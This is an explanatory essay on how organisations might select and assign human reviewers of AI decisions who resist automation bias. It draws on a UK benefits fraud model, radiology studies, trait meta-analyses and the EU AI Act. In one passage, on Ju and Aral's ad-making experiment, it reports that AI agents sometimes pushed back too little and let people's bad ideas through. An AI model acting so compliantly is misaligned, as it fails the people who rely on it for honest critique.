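# Selecting human reviewers of AI decisions for resistance to automation bias

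## What reviewers of AI decisions do and what resisting automation bias means

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person supervises an AI system, normally with the authority to change what the system does or undo its effects. Much of this oversight is case review. The system produces an output about one case (this claim looks fraudulent, this scan looks clear, this post breaks the rules), and a reviewer sees the case and accepts or overrides the output. Organisations set up case review to catch the system's mistakes and because people tend to want a human to be accountable for decisions about them.

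One well-known mistake that reviewers make is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when available evidence shows that it is wrong. If some people are less prone to it than others, an obvious remedy is to choose them as reviewers. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the job involves and what doing it well means.

### Three reviewing jobs

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays a benefit called Universal Credit, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can request an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion in total. A machine-learning model scores requests for fraud risk, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's public register of algorithms. An employee reviews the available information on each high-risk request and approves or declines it. Trendall (2026) reports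 in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that employees declined around 7,000 of these requests over three years. For requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved, the median delay was one day, according to DWP's 2025 fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

Unusually, DWP does not show the employee the risk score or reveal that the model made the referral, and it mixes in requests from a control group. The employee may well guess that something about a request looked odd, but has no explicit advice to defer to.

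By contrast, a radiologist who reads scans with AI assistance can see the AI's suggestion. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-generated grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. They were significantly less accurate when the grade was wrong. Because they could see the image throughout, this is a fair illustration of automation bias and not just of missing information.

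Content moderation adds a second layer of review. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, software removes most posts that break the rules, and a smaller number go to human moderators. Users can then appeal to the Oversight Board, which re-examines Meta's decisions. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

The moderator and the Board member both review AI decisions, but at different points. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) uses this difference to distinguish two types of overseer. First-degree overseers, such as the moderator, the radiologist, the benefits officer or a judge who is given a risk score, take part in the decision and can affect its outcome. Second-degree overseers, such as appeals bodies and auditors, can only correct what the system, alone or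 with a first-degree overseer, has already decided. If no human takes part in the individual decision, only second-degree review is possible once the system is in operation.

The two roles may call for different people. A doctor who uses an AI system to choose a treatment has to know medicine and how to work with the system. Laux suggests that an auditor of the same system may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. The AI's output may also influence the two kinds of reviewer differently. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, but the effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Laux infers that an untrained second-degree reviewer, who has to choose between the algorithm and someone else's judgement, might be more susceptible to automation bias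 than a first-degree reviewer. This is a conjecture from laboratory experiments that did not involve AI oversight, but it is a reason not to assume that one type of person suits both roles.

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the people who do these jobs are usually either experts in the subject of the decision or oversight specialists trained in how AI systems fail.

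### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition of automation bias, in which people use the output of an automated aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this definition, a reviewer shows automation bias when they stop looking at the evidence because the AI has already answered. Siding with the AI after checking the evidence and finding it ambiguous is not automation bias, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

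Complacency is closely related to automation bias. It affects people who monitor an automated process, such as an autopilot or a chemical plant. When the process has worked well so far and other tasks compete for attention, the operator checks it too rarely and notices a fault late or never. Complacency is a failure to monitor when no decision is required, whereas automation bias is making a bad decision because of the system's advice. In practice the two overlap, and a reviewer on the four-hundredth case of the day could easily be affected by both. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, and that a long spell without bad consequences can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

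Overreliance is accepting wrong AI outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones, whatever the reason. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. Reviewers may also lack the time to check an output or the information that would expose an error. Or they may see the error and still let it through. EDPS notes that operators sometimes hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right. Selecting people who resist automation bias would not solve that problem. Underreliance also has several causes, including overconfidence in one's own judgement and algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human over algorithmic predictions even when the algorithm is more accurate.

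### Four outcomes and two rates

An AI output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Right decision | False override (underreliance) |
| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error (overreliance) | Caught error |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer overrides. Summarising a reviewer's record takes both rates, because they have different denominators and one can't be inferred from the other. A reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because they also override every correct output.

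How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is much easier to record than either rate, but it is a poor substitute. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They point out that two common measures, how often participants agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, don't account for whether the advice was correct.

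Even the catch rate is an imperfect measure of resistance to automation bias. Suppose a radiologist would have misread a particular scan without any AI. If the AI makes the same mistake and the radiologist accepts it, the case counts as a missed error, yet the advice may not have influenced the radiologist. To separate errors caused by the advice from errors people would have made anyway, experimenters ask participants for their own answer first, then show the AI's, then ask again. Twenty of the 22 experiments did this. Experimenters can then look only at cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong, and see whether the person kept the right answer. Raees and Papangelis report that about half of the studies took this approach, which dates from 2023.

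Reviewers usually see the AI's output from the start, so their employer can observe only whether they finally accept or override it. A high catch rate may then reflect skill at the underlying task as much as resistance to automation bias. This matters less to an employer who only wants errors caught than to one who hopes to find good reviewers by testing their susceptibility to automation bias, because task skill may contribute more to good reviewing than the resistance the test measures.

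### Two reviewers compared

An invented example shows how the two rates interact. An AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 wrong and 950 right. Each decision has only two options, so an override corrects a wrong decision but makes a right one wrong.

Reviewer A catches 60% of the wrong outputs and falsely overrides 2% of the right ones. A therefore misses 20 errors and adds 19 new ones. Reviewer B is far more resistant to the AI's advice and catches 90% of the wrong outputs, but falsely overrides 10% of the right ones. B misses only 5 errors but adds 95 new ones.

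| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| False overrides | 0 | 19 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 50 | 39 | 100 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 10 and a false override costs 1 | 500 | 219 | 145 |

B leads to twice as many wrong decisions as having no reviewer at all. The AI's right outputs outnumber its wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even a modest rate of false overrides adds many errors. Counting overrides can also be misleading. Of A's 49 overrides, 19 were mistaken, but the total looks like near-perfect judgement because the AI made 50 errors.

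The ranking reverses in the last row of the table, where a missed error does ten times the harm of a false override and B is the better choice, at 145 against A's 219. The two reviewers are level when a missed error does about five times the harm. The ranking also depends on the AI's error rate. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, B would overtake A once the AI got more than about 21% of its decisions wrong.

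One might conclude that B is simply the sharper reviewer and too eager. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, makes that idea precise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems in the same way. The theory separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from how much suspicion the person needs before acting (the threshold). The usual measure of sensitivity is

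d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For A this gives 0.25 + 2.05, or about 2.3, and for B 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. So B is somewhat better at telling wrong from right, and most of the difference between them is threshold. If B could become as reluctant to override as A, with a false override rate of 2%, the same formula predicts a catch rate of about 69%. About 34 decisions would then be wrong, which beats A. This rests on the standard version of the model, and on B being able to shift the threshold on request, which real people may or may not manage. Still, it means that an organisation which hires for a high catch rate might be paying for a habit of suspicion that it could have produced, or reduced, with an instruction.

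Assuming that an override always flips the decision makes reviewers look better than they are. Mammograms have more than two possible grades, so a radiologist who rightly rejects the AI's grade can replace it with another wrong one. In other settings, an override only sends the case on for more checks, so wrongly overriding the AI does less harm.

Resistance to automated advice is therefore the wrong thing to select for on its own, because the most resistant reviewer is one who never accepts any. An organisation wants the reviewer whose mistakes do the least harm overall, which depends on how it weighs missed errors against false overrides. At DWP, a missed error leaves a legitimate claimant without an advance, though the claimant can ask again, and a false override gives a fraudster an advance, which averages about £570. Psychologists cannot say how many false overrides are as bad as one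 missed error. The department has to decide that, and the best type of reviewer depends on its decision.

### The vocabulary of selection and four positions

Selection means deciding who becomes a reviewer, and assignment means deciding which reviewer gets which cases. Assignment can be useful even when the staff is fixed, for instance if one reviewer is good with scans of dense breast tissue and another is not. Both involve forecasting later job performance (the criterion) from something the organisation measures beforehand (the predictor), such as a test score or years of experience.

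The validity coefficient, r, is the correlation between predictor and criterion. At r = 0 the predictor does not help forecast later performance, and at r = 1 it ranks people perfectly. Between these values, r determines how far from average a person is expected to perform. If r = 0.3, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, perform 0.3 standard deviations above average on the job.

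A good criterion is hard to find in this field because somebody has to know which AI outputs were wrong. In its fairness assessment, DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee then denied the payment. The department can use this measure to track its model but not to assess its employees, because when an employee wrongly turns away a legitimate claimant, the referral still counts as correct. To compare reviewers, DWP would need an independent finding on at least a sample of requests.

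It is also unclear how much of a reviewer's performance comes from the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and ten of them concern the technical design or the working environment, such as time pressure and the options for intervening. Of the six they class as individual, exhaustion and training are hardly things to hire for. Sterz and colleagues offer the list as a set of examples, so the count is only weak evidence.

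There are four broad answers to the question of how to get good reviewers:

- Screening by traits means measuring candidates' ability and personality and choosing those whose scores forecast good reviewing.
- Appointing experts means giving the job to people who know the subject well enough to see for themselves that an output is wrong, which is also the direction in which the EU's legal demand for competent overseers points.
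- Testing on planted errors means inserting wrong AI outputs with known right answers into realistic work and choosing the people who catch them without overriding much else.
- Redesigning the process means worrying less about who the reviewer is and changing what the reviewer sees and when, as DWP did by withholding the risk score.

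## The case for screening reviewers by ability and personality

Some people catch more of an automated system's failures than others. If a short test could identify them, an organisation could improve its reviewing by hiring them, without changing the AI system or how it presents cases. Screening is also cheap, because a memory test or personality questionnaire takes minutes and the employer pays for it once per candidate, whereas slower or duplicated reviewing costs money on every case.

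Researchers in military selection and in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) make this argument. As a precedent, air forces have long used aptitude tests to choose pilots, and aviation authorities use them to choose trainee air traffic controllers. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, credit past selection efforts with better job performance, lower training costs, a better fit between people and jobs, and retention of qualified staff. They wrote for the US Air Force Research Laboratory because more and more Air Force jobs involve supervising automation, and the entry tests might not measure what those jobs demand. They also cite meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in which general mental ability, roughly what IQ tests measure, correlates with job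 performance at .40 or more after corrections, and more strongly in more complex jobs.

Pilot selection is only a partial precedent. A flying school soon finds out which trainees can't fly, so it can check its selection tests against results. An organisation that reviews AI outputs often doesn't know which of its reviewers' decisions were right, as at DWP, so it has to rely on evidence from other jobs.

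### How a trait could affect monitoring

Brady and colleagues think a trait affects performance through the operator's state of mind. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and insecure, is the clearest example. A neurotic operator gets stressed more easily when several things happen at once. Stress reduces working memory, the capacity to hold and process the information a task needs, so the operator loses track and misses a signal. On this account, neuroticism should matter much more in a busy control room than in a calm one.

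There are similar arguments for other traits. People with more working memory seem to stay alert better through long quiet periods. People with good attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will, can watch more things without neglecting any. Conscientious people are careful and persistent, which should help them keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

Some of these traits can help or hurt. Conscientious people may also insist on doing tasks themselves that the automation would do better. Agreeable people tend to trust others, and apparently machines too, which is useful when the system is good but dangerous when it is bad.

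### The Air Force meta-analysis

Most of what researchers knew about traits and automation came from small experiments with conflicting results, so Brady and colleagues pooled them. A study qualified if it measured at least one of the traits and at least one of the outcomes of interest. It counted as evidence on performance with automation only if its participants also interacted with an automated system or received its help. Steering a drone by remote control did not qualify, because the person controls the drone directly. Many studies had measured traits without reporting the correlations, so the team calculated them from other statistics or got them from the original researchers.

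For each trait they calculated a sample-weighted correlation, in which larger studies count for more:

r̄ = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …),

where n is the number of people in a study and r is the correlation it found. A study of 30 people with r = .60 and a study of 90 people with r = .20 would give .30, not the simple average of .40.

They did this for three kinds of performance: working with automation, monitoring (watching for rare signals over a long period) and multitasking. These are the main results, with dashes for omitted combinations.

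| Trait | With automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | .52 | – | – |
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Fluid intelligence (solving new problems) | no studies | .40 | .42 |
| Attentional control, self-reported | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |
| Boredom proneness | .31 | – | – |
| Video game experience | .30 | – | – |

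(The paragraph that gives the monitoring figures for fluid intelligence, working memory and attentional control calls the outcome "multitasking". This looks like a slip, because it stands under the heading for monitoring and a later paragraph gives different figures for multitasking.)

The ability results are impressive by the standards of personnel selection. Brady and colleagues suggest that working memory might be especially useful as a selection tool, and think military test batteries probably already include suitable tests. Spatial ability has the higher correlation but may generalize less well. Most of the studies used simulators with maps and moving vehicles, and Brady and colleagues doubt that the link would be as strong in non-visual work. Spatial ability might help a radiologist, but it is harder to see why it would help a benefits officer reading an application.

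The personality estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness runs from .08 to .42, so it could account for anywhere from less than 1% to about 18% of the differences in performance. The estimate for extraversion is near zero, with an interval from −.44 to .36, which provides almost no information. The personality figures are meant as a summary of a young field and a guide for further research.

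The effect of conscientiousness also depends on the task. It helps with monitoring but slightly hurts multitasking, where every study in the pool found a negative correlation. An employer screening for it would need to know which kind of task the reviewing job resembles. Someone who examines one scan at a time is mostly monitoring, while a moderator who switches between a queue, a rulebook and a chat window may be doing both.

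Oddly, the positive figure for boredom proneness means that people who get bored easily perform better. Brady and colleagues explain it by saying that attention is hard to keep up during long periods of monitoring, but that is a reason to expect easily bored people to perform worse. Perhaps some studies scored the scale in the opposite direction, or someone left out a minus sign. Either way, an employer who took the figure at face value would favor applicants who get bored easily.

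There is one respect in which the meta-analysis probably undersells personality. Many of the experiments measured it with very short questionnaires, such as one that covers all five major traits in ten questions. Short questionnaires tend to have low reliability, meaning that much of the variation in their scores is due to chance and not to lasting differences between people. This shrinks the correlations:

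observed r = r with a perfect test × √reliability.

If, for illustration, the conscientiousness questionnaires had a reliability of .5, an employer who used a longer one with a reliability of .8 could expect the correlation to rise from .26 to about .33. The paper describes low reliability as a serious problem with the literature. The personality correlations could therefore be higher than they look, though better questionnaires would not remove the sign changes.

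### Reacting to one failure after another

*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016), a simulated-cockpit study by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center, comes closest to directly recommending that operators be selected this way. Operators often react slowly to a second failure because they are still dealing with the first, which is called cognitive lock-up. Earlier research had attributed this to features of the task and the automation, but participants differed a lot, and Jipp's study explains why.

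*Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study in which 85 students aged 18 to 39 monitored automated aircraft functions on displays like those of an Airbus A320. The researcher also measured their working memory and sustained attention with standard tests. During the monitoring task, the autopilot failed first, then one of the engines.

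As expected, people reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both, with a small advantage at the first failure and a larger one at the second. Jipp concluded that employers should consider selecting personnel to reduce cognitive lock-up, along with training operators of lower ability.

This is a good argument for screening people who may face a cascade of failures, but reviewers of AI decisions mostly face isolated ones. A wrong fraud flag in the morning has little to do with another in the afternoon, so the small advantage at the first failure may be the relevant result. A cockpit also has displays for showing failures, and the participants' job was to react to them quickly. A wrong AI output usually looks just like a right one, so the reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong.

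### Performance with automation and acceptance of wrong advice

The biggest weakness in the case for screening is that most of these studies measured how well or how fast people did a task overall, while employers want to know whether a reviewer will accept wrong outputs.

With a reliable system, a reviewer who catches more errors can be less accurate overall. Reviewer B in the earlier example caught 90% of the errors but got twice as many decisions wrong as someone who accepted everything. In a study that scored overall accuracy, the person who accepted everything would score higher, and a trait that makes people defer would seem helpful.

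Agreeableness correlates at .15 with performance. It also correlates with trust in automation, and Brady and colleagues suspect that this trust explains the link to performance. If they are right, an employer who screens for agreeableness would be choosing people who are more inclined to go along with the AI, which is close to the opposite of what the screening is for. Brady and colleagues expect the value of a trusting disposition to depend on how reliable the automation is.

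It is also hard to predict how conscientiousness would affect a reviewer. Brady and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Lin in which, under a heavy workload, conscientious people relied less on automation, were less accurate and missed more tasks. Relying less on automation is a defect in a drone operator, but it could help a reviewer when the automation is wrong. However, the pooled studies also link conscientiousness to higher trust in automation.

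In its meta-analysis, the Air Force team could not estimate how any trait relates to complacency, the outcome on its list closest to automation bias, because too few studies had measured comparable outcomes. Some individual studies report that people with better attentional control are less complacent, which fits the case for screening. But in an experiment with an automated targeting aid, working memory did not predict complacency among younger or older adults. One null result does not refute the case for screening, but working memory is the trait the team recommends most strongly, so it would be useful to know whether it is related to complacency.

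A longer simulation gives little support to screening by personality. For two hours, 131 students supervised four simulated drones while an automated aid recommended how to classify images. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and about 87% for others. None of the five major personality traits predicted accuracy, or how often students confirmed the aid's recommendation, better than chance. Students who became distressed during the task did leave more images unexamined. Neurotic students were more likely to become distressed, but that link was too weak for neuroticism to predict performance.

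### Questionnaires about complacency

If general traits are too remote from the problem, one can try to measure the tendency to over-rely on automation directly. In the early 1990s Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a set of 20 statements about everyday automation, such as that cash machines save people time compared with a bank teller. People who agree with many of the statements supposedly have a greater potential for complacency.

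Singh et al. (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, tested 24 people who were not pilots. In a simplified flight simulator, they steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines and other systems. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction and the participants had to spot it, which makes the task much closer to a reviewer's job than a reaction-time test is.

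Among people who scored high on the scale, those with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures, a correlation of −.42 that the researchers called modest. Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring.

The correlation of −.42 is very imprecise because it comes from so few people. If it had covered all 24 participants, its 95% interval would run from about −.70 to −.02. But it covered only the high scorers, and if they were half of the group, the interval would run from about −.80 to +.20. Looking at a subgroup is also risky because even a small sample can be divided in many ways, and one subgroup may show a correlation by chance.

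A second experiment used the same scale. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes how Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 undergraduates, along with questionnaires on boredom proneness and everyday lapses such as failing to notice a road sign. They split the students at the median score and had them do the simulator task for two 40-minute sessions on different days. Students in the more complacent half were worse at monitoring the automated system. (DeVries (2001), in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, a master's thesis by one of Prinzel's co-authors, covers the same three traits and is probably the same experiment, so it should not count as a further confirmation.)

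However, the complacent half were also worse at steering, which they did by hand, so complacency about automation can't explain that difference. The scale may therefore have picked out students who were less able or less interested in general. That would still help an employer who only wants good performers, but a test of the task itself would probably find them more directly.

Self-reports also pose a practical problem. Job applicants, unlike students in an experiment, have a reason to lie when asked about cash machines, because they can guess that the employer wants reviewers with a healthy suspicion of machines. The Air Force meta-analysis also relied on self-reports for attentional control and every personality trait. High scores on tests of working memory and reasoning are much harder to fake, though demographic groups tend to differ in their average scores on ability tests.

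### Who follows a wrong answer from a chatbot

The older experiments involved engines and drones, but a more recent one involves language models, and its outcome is very close to the one that matters here. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, sounding equally confident in both cases.

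In the first of their three experiments, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them had the chatbot. People without it solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when its answers were right and 32% when they were wrong. Using it was optional, and people opened it for roughly half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time.

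Afterwards the participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and took a two-minute reasoning test, among other things. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust, and about a quarter as high for each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability. This is probably the best recent evidence for screening reviewers, since the tests took almost no time and the study measured whether people accepted wrong advice.

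In the second experiment, with 485 people, trust again predicted who followed the chatbot, but reasoning ability did not. This may not contradict the first experiment, where the figure for reasoning ability covered only wrong answers, because the second experiment's figures cover all the chatbot's advice. If people who reason well accept more good answers and reject more bad ones, the two tendencies could cancel out in the total. For trust, the overall figure could instead overstate the value of screening, because people who distrust AI may reject its right answers too. Selecting them would then raise false overrides along with catches, as with the suspicious Reviewer B.

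Psychologists also study cognitive style, meaning how people like to think rather than how well they can. The usual measure is need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition solved more of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, but they also consulted it less. Among people who had consulted it, need for cognition did not clearly predict who accepted a wrong answer, nor did it in the second experiment. Its benefit may therefore come largely from consulting the AI less, which reviewers can't do if their screens show its output on every case.

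Need for cognition may matter more when paired with the right procedure. Harvard researchers tested forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, people with a high need for cognition benefited most. An employer that uses such steps might have a reason to screen for this trait, even if it is not much use alone.

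Shaw and Nave's participants were also solving puzzles with nothing at stake, unlike people doing professional work. In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they had asked the AI for, against 20% in the control group. Much of the apparent difference between people might shrink or grow once they have a reason to care, and a screening test given to applicants can't reveal that.

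Studies of visual search could help show whether findings from puzzles apply to jobs such as reading scans or checking luggage. In *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025) had people look for a target letter among similar ones, with an AI that indicated whether the target was there. They first measured each person's accuracy without help, then set the AI to the same accuracy. Otherwise, weak searchers would have had better reason than strong ones to follow the AI, and the researchers could have mistaken sensible reliance for gullibility. They compared reliance on the AI with personality, need for cognition and trust in automation. They presented the study as a conference poster, and the published abstract contains no results.

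### Matching people to AI systems by personality

A trait that does not make someone a better reviewer overall might still make them better at reviewing a particular system's decisions. It would then be useful for assigning reviewers to systems, even if it did not help in selecting them.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, tested a version of this idea. They paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make display ads for a think tank. They randomly assigned each agent instructions to act high or low on each of the five major personality traits. Each pair worked in a shared workspace for 40 minutes, chatting and editing text and pictures, and the person decided which ads to submit. A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the ads.

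Extraverted people produced ads 0.39 standard deviations worse when paired with a conscientious agent, and conscientious people's ads were 0.29 worse with an agreeable one. These effects are fairly large for what amounted to one line of instructions to the AI. In the chat logs for the three worst pairings, the researchers found that the agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more. It may have been too compliant and let people's bad ideas through.

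Ju and Aral randomised the AI's personality but not the human's, so their experiment shows what happens when a given person gets a different agent. An employer who keeps the AI and replaces the person also changes everything else about the reviewer, such as experience and skill. The finding is therefore a better reason to adjust the AI to the reviewer than to allocate reviewers to AI systems by personality.

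Making ads together is also very different from checking someone's decisions. The experiment had no wrong outputs for people to catch. A good creative partnership may even involve easy agreement, which makes a bad reviewer. Many of the systems organisations want reviewed, like the model that scores benefit claims, have no conversational style to match.

### Combining weak predictors

Defenders of screening can concede most of this and still make a good case for combining several tests, because weak predictors can together make a decent one. Employers already do this when they select staff.

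How much they add up depends on how far they overlap. If k tests each have validity r and each pair of them correlates at c, the simple sum of the scores has validity

R = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

If three tests each have r = .25 and don't correlate with each other at all, their total reaches .43, which is as good as working memory in the Air Force figures. If they correlate with each other at .67, the total reaches only .28, because they largely measure the same thing. The three questionnaires in the experiment that Gawron describes, on complacency, boredom and everyday lapses, correlated at about .67 on average, so giving candidates all three would add little to giving them just one.

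Other combinations are more promising. The traits that Shaw and Nave measured in their first experiment hardly correlated with each other, so trust in AI and reasoning ability would each add information that the other doesn't. Working memory (.43) and conscientiousness (.26) would together reach about .50 if they were unrelated. Two ability tests usually overlap more. If working memory and spatial ability correlated at .5, adding working memory to spatial ability would improve the forecast only from .52 to about .56.

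This arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't fix the criterion, because combining tests that predict overall performance with automation only improves the prediction of that performance. If one test works by measuring a trait that makes people more trusting, the combined score will select for trust more efficiently. Combining tests also doesn't correct a wrong sign, so a formula that gave points for boredom proneness would make selection worse if the true correlation were negative.

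The proper remedy is for employers to test the formula on their own reviewers by giving the tests to current staff, recording their catch rates and false override rates, and seeing which scores predict those rates. An employer needs about 85 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3 at the usual significance level, and more than 190 to detect a correlation of .2. Fitting weights for several tests at once takes even more reviewers, because weights fitted to a small group partly reflect chance and predict less well in the next group. A large platform could do this with its moderators, but a hospital with a dozen radiologists would have to work with other hospitals or rely on published figures from quite different work.

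Brady and colleagues also propose tests that resemble the job, such as a monitoring exercise. They think these could predict performance well because they overlap with the job, although little research had checked this when they wrote. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, have since tried something similar in simulated air traffic control. Participants first judged by themselves whether pairs of aircraft were on course to conflict. They then supervised automation that did this for them and sometimes failed. Those who had been better at the manual task intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed.

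Much of the variation remained unexplained, and the researchers suggest that other cognitive skills may account for it. Still, the participants who were best at catching the automation's mistakes tended to be those who could do the task themselves. An employer can select for that ability directly by hiring people who already know the job.

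## The case for appointing reviewers by expertise

People who could have made a decision themselves are well placed to notice when a machine makes it badly. A radiologist who looks at a scan forms an opinion of what it shows and can compare the AI's grade with that opinion. Someone without the training can only judge how plausible the grade seems. On this view, resistance to automation bias comes mostly from knowing the subject, so employers should select for that knowledge and give less weight to memory span and personality.

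Experiments on people who check language models' answers offer some support for appointing reviewers by expertise. In one of them, participants who looked things up online became more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong, which suggests that searching is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The same researchers reanalysed earlier experiments in which people had done better, and concluded that those people had probably done well because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so the argument is strongest where experts still know more than the model.

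Recognising a good answer can be much easier than producing one, so a reviewer does not always need to be able to make a decision to see that it is wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems along with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. When a team did not know the answer and had to work out which AI to trust, it picked the correct one 83% of the time. But these players had a lot of background knowledge to judge by, and novices would probably have done worse.

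### Why qualifications appeal to employers

Expertise is easier to select for than most traits because somebody else has usually tested it already. A hospital can look up a radiologist on a medical register in a few minutes, and registration requires years of exams and supervised practice. A medical licence is also much harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire.

Appointing experts is also easy to defend to the people whose cases they review. A patient will probably find a qualified doctor more reassuring than someone with a good score on a memory test. Professionals also often have a licence to lose, which gives them a reason to take the checking seriously.

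In some fields, expertise may be almost the only thing an employer can select for, because there is no independent way to tell which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a court ruling has no right answer other than the one another legal procedure reaches. Judgements of fairness are similarly hard to check. Suppose a hiring system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum that the system's provider might set, yet a reviewer who looked at the candidates could reasonably think the process fair. An employer can't score that reviewer as right or wrong without first deciding whose judgement of fairness to use as the standard.

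Even where a right answer exists, it often comes from experts. In the experiments with radiologists and tutors described below, the researchers got the right answers from senior members of each profession. Selecting reviewers by testing them therefore still requires experts to write the answer key.

A qualification shows that someone once met a standard, but it doesn't show how skilled they are now, and relying on AI may weaken their skills.

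### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires reviewers to be chosen by competence, at least on paper. Under Article 26(2), a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". High-risk systems include many of those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, asylum and public services. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

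Competence and training are qualifications of the person. Authority and support are conditions of work, which the employer has to provide however good the person is. Article 26(2) names no degree, licence or length of experience, so each deployer has to work out what competence means for its own system. (For some biometric identification systems, the Act also requires two competent people to verify a match.)

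Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. It requires the provider, the company that develops the AI system, to deliver the system so that overseers can remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier provision of EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and they find it odd that legislators named only this one and not, for instance, algorithm aversion. They suggest the choice may reflect a preference for human autonomy, in which wrongly rejecting an AI's output is less serious than wrongly following it. In that case, legislators would accept a higher false override rate in exchange for a higher catch rate.

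This division of duties leaves a gap, because the provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls who does the reviewing, how many cases they get and how tired they are. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the two articles together. They argue that if legislators cared enough about automation bias to name it, deployers should also have to make reviewers aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but it does not bind courts. They list training, more diverse teams, and testing people's susceptibility to bias before selecting them among the measures deployers control, and their reading does not give professional titles priority over test results.

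In practice, the law may still lead deployers to choose reviewers by title. Automation bias would be hard to prove, because one decision rarely reveals it, re-running the work as an experiment would cost too much, and people may dispute the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the evidence to come mainly from expert witnesses who examine how the oversight worked, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. By contrast, a regulator can check a diploma in a minute, which gives cautious deployers a reason to appoint reviewers who have one.

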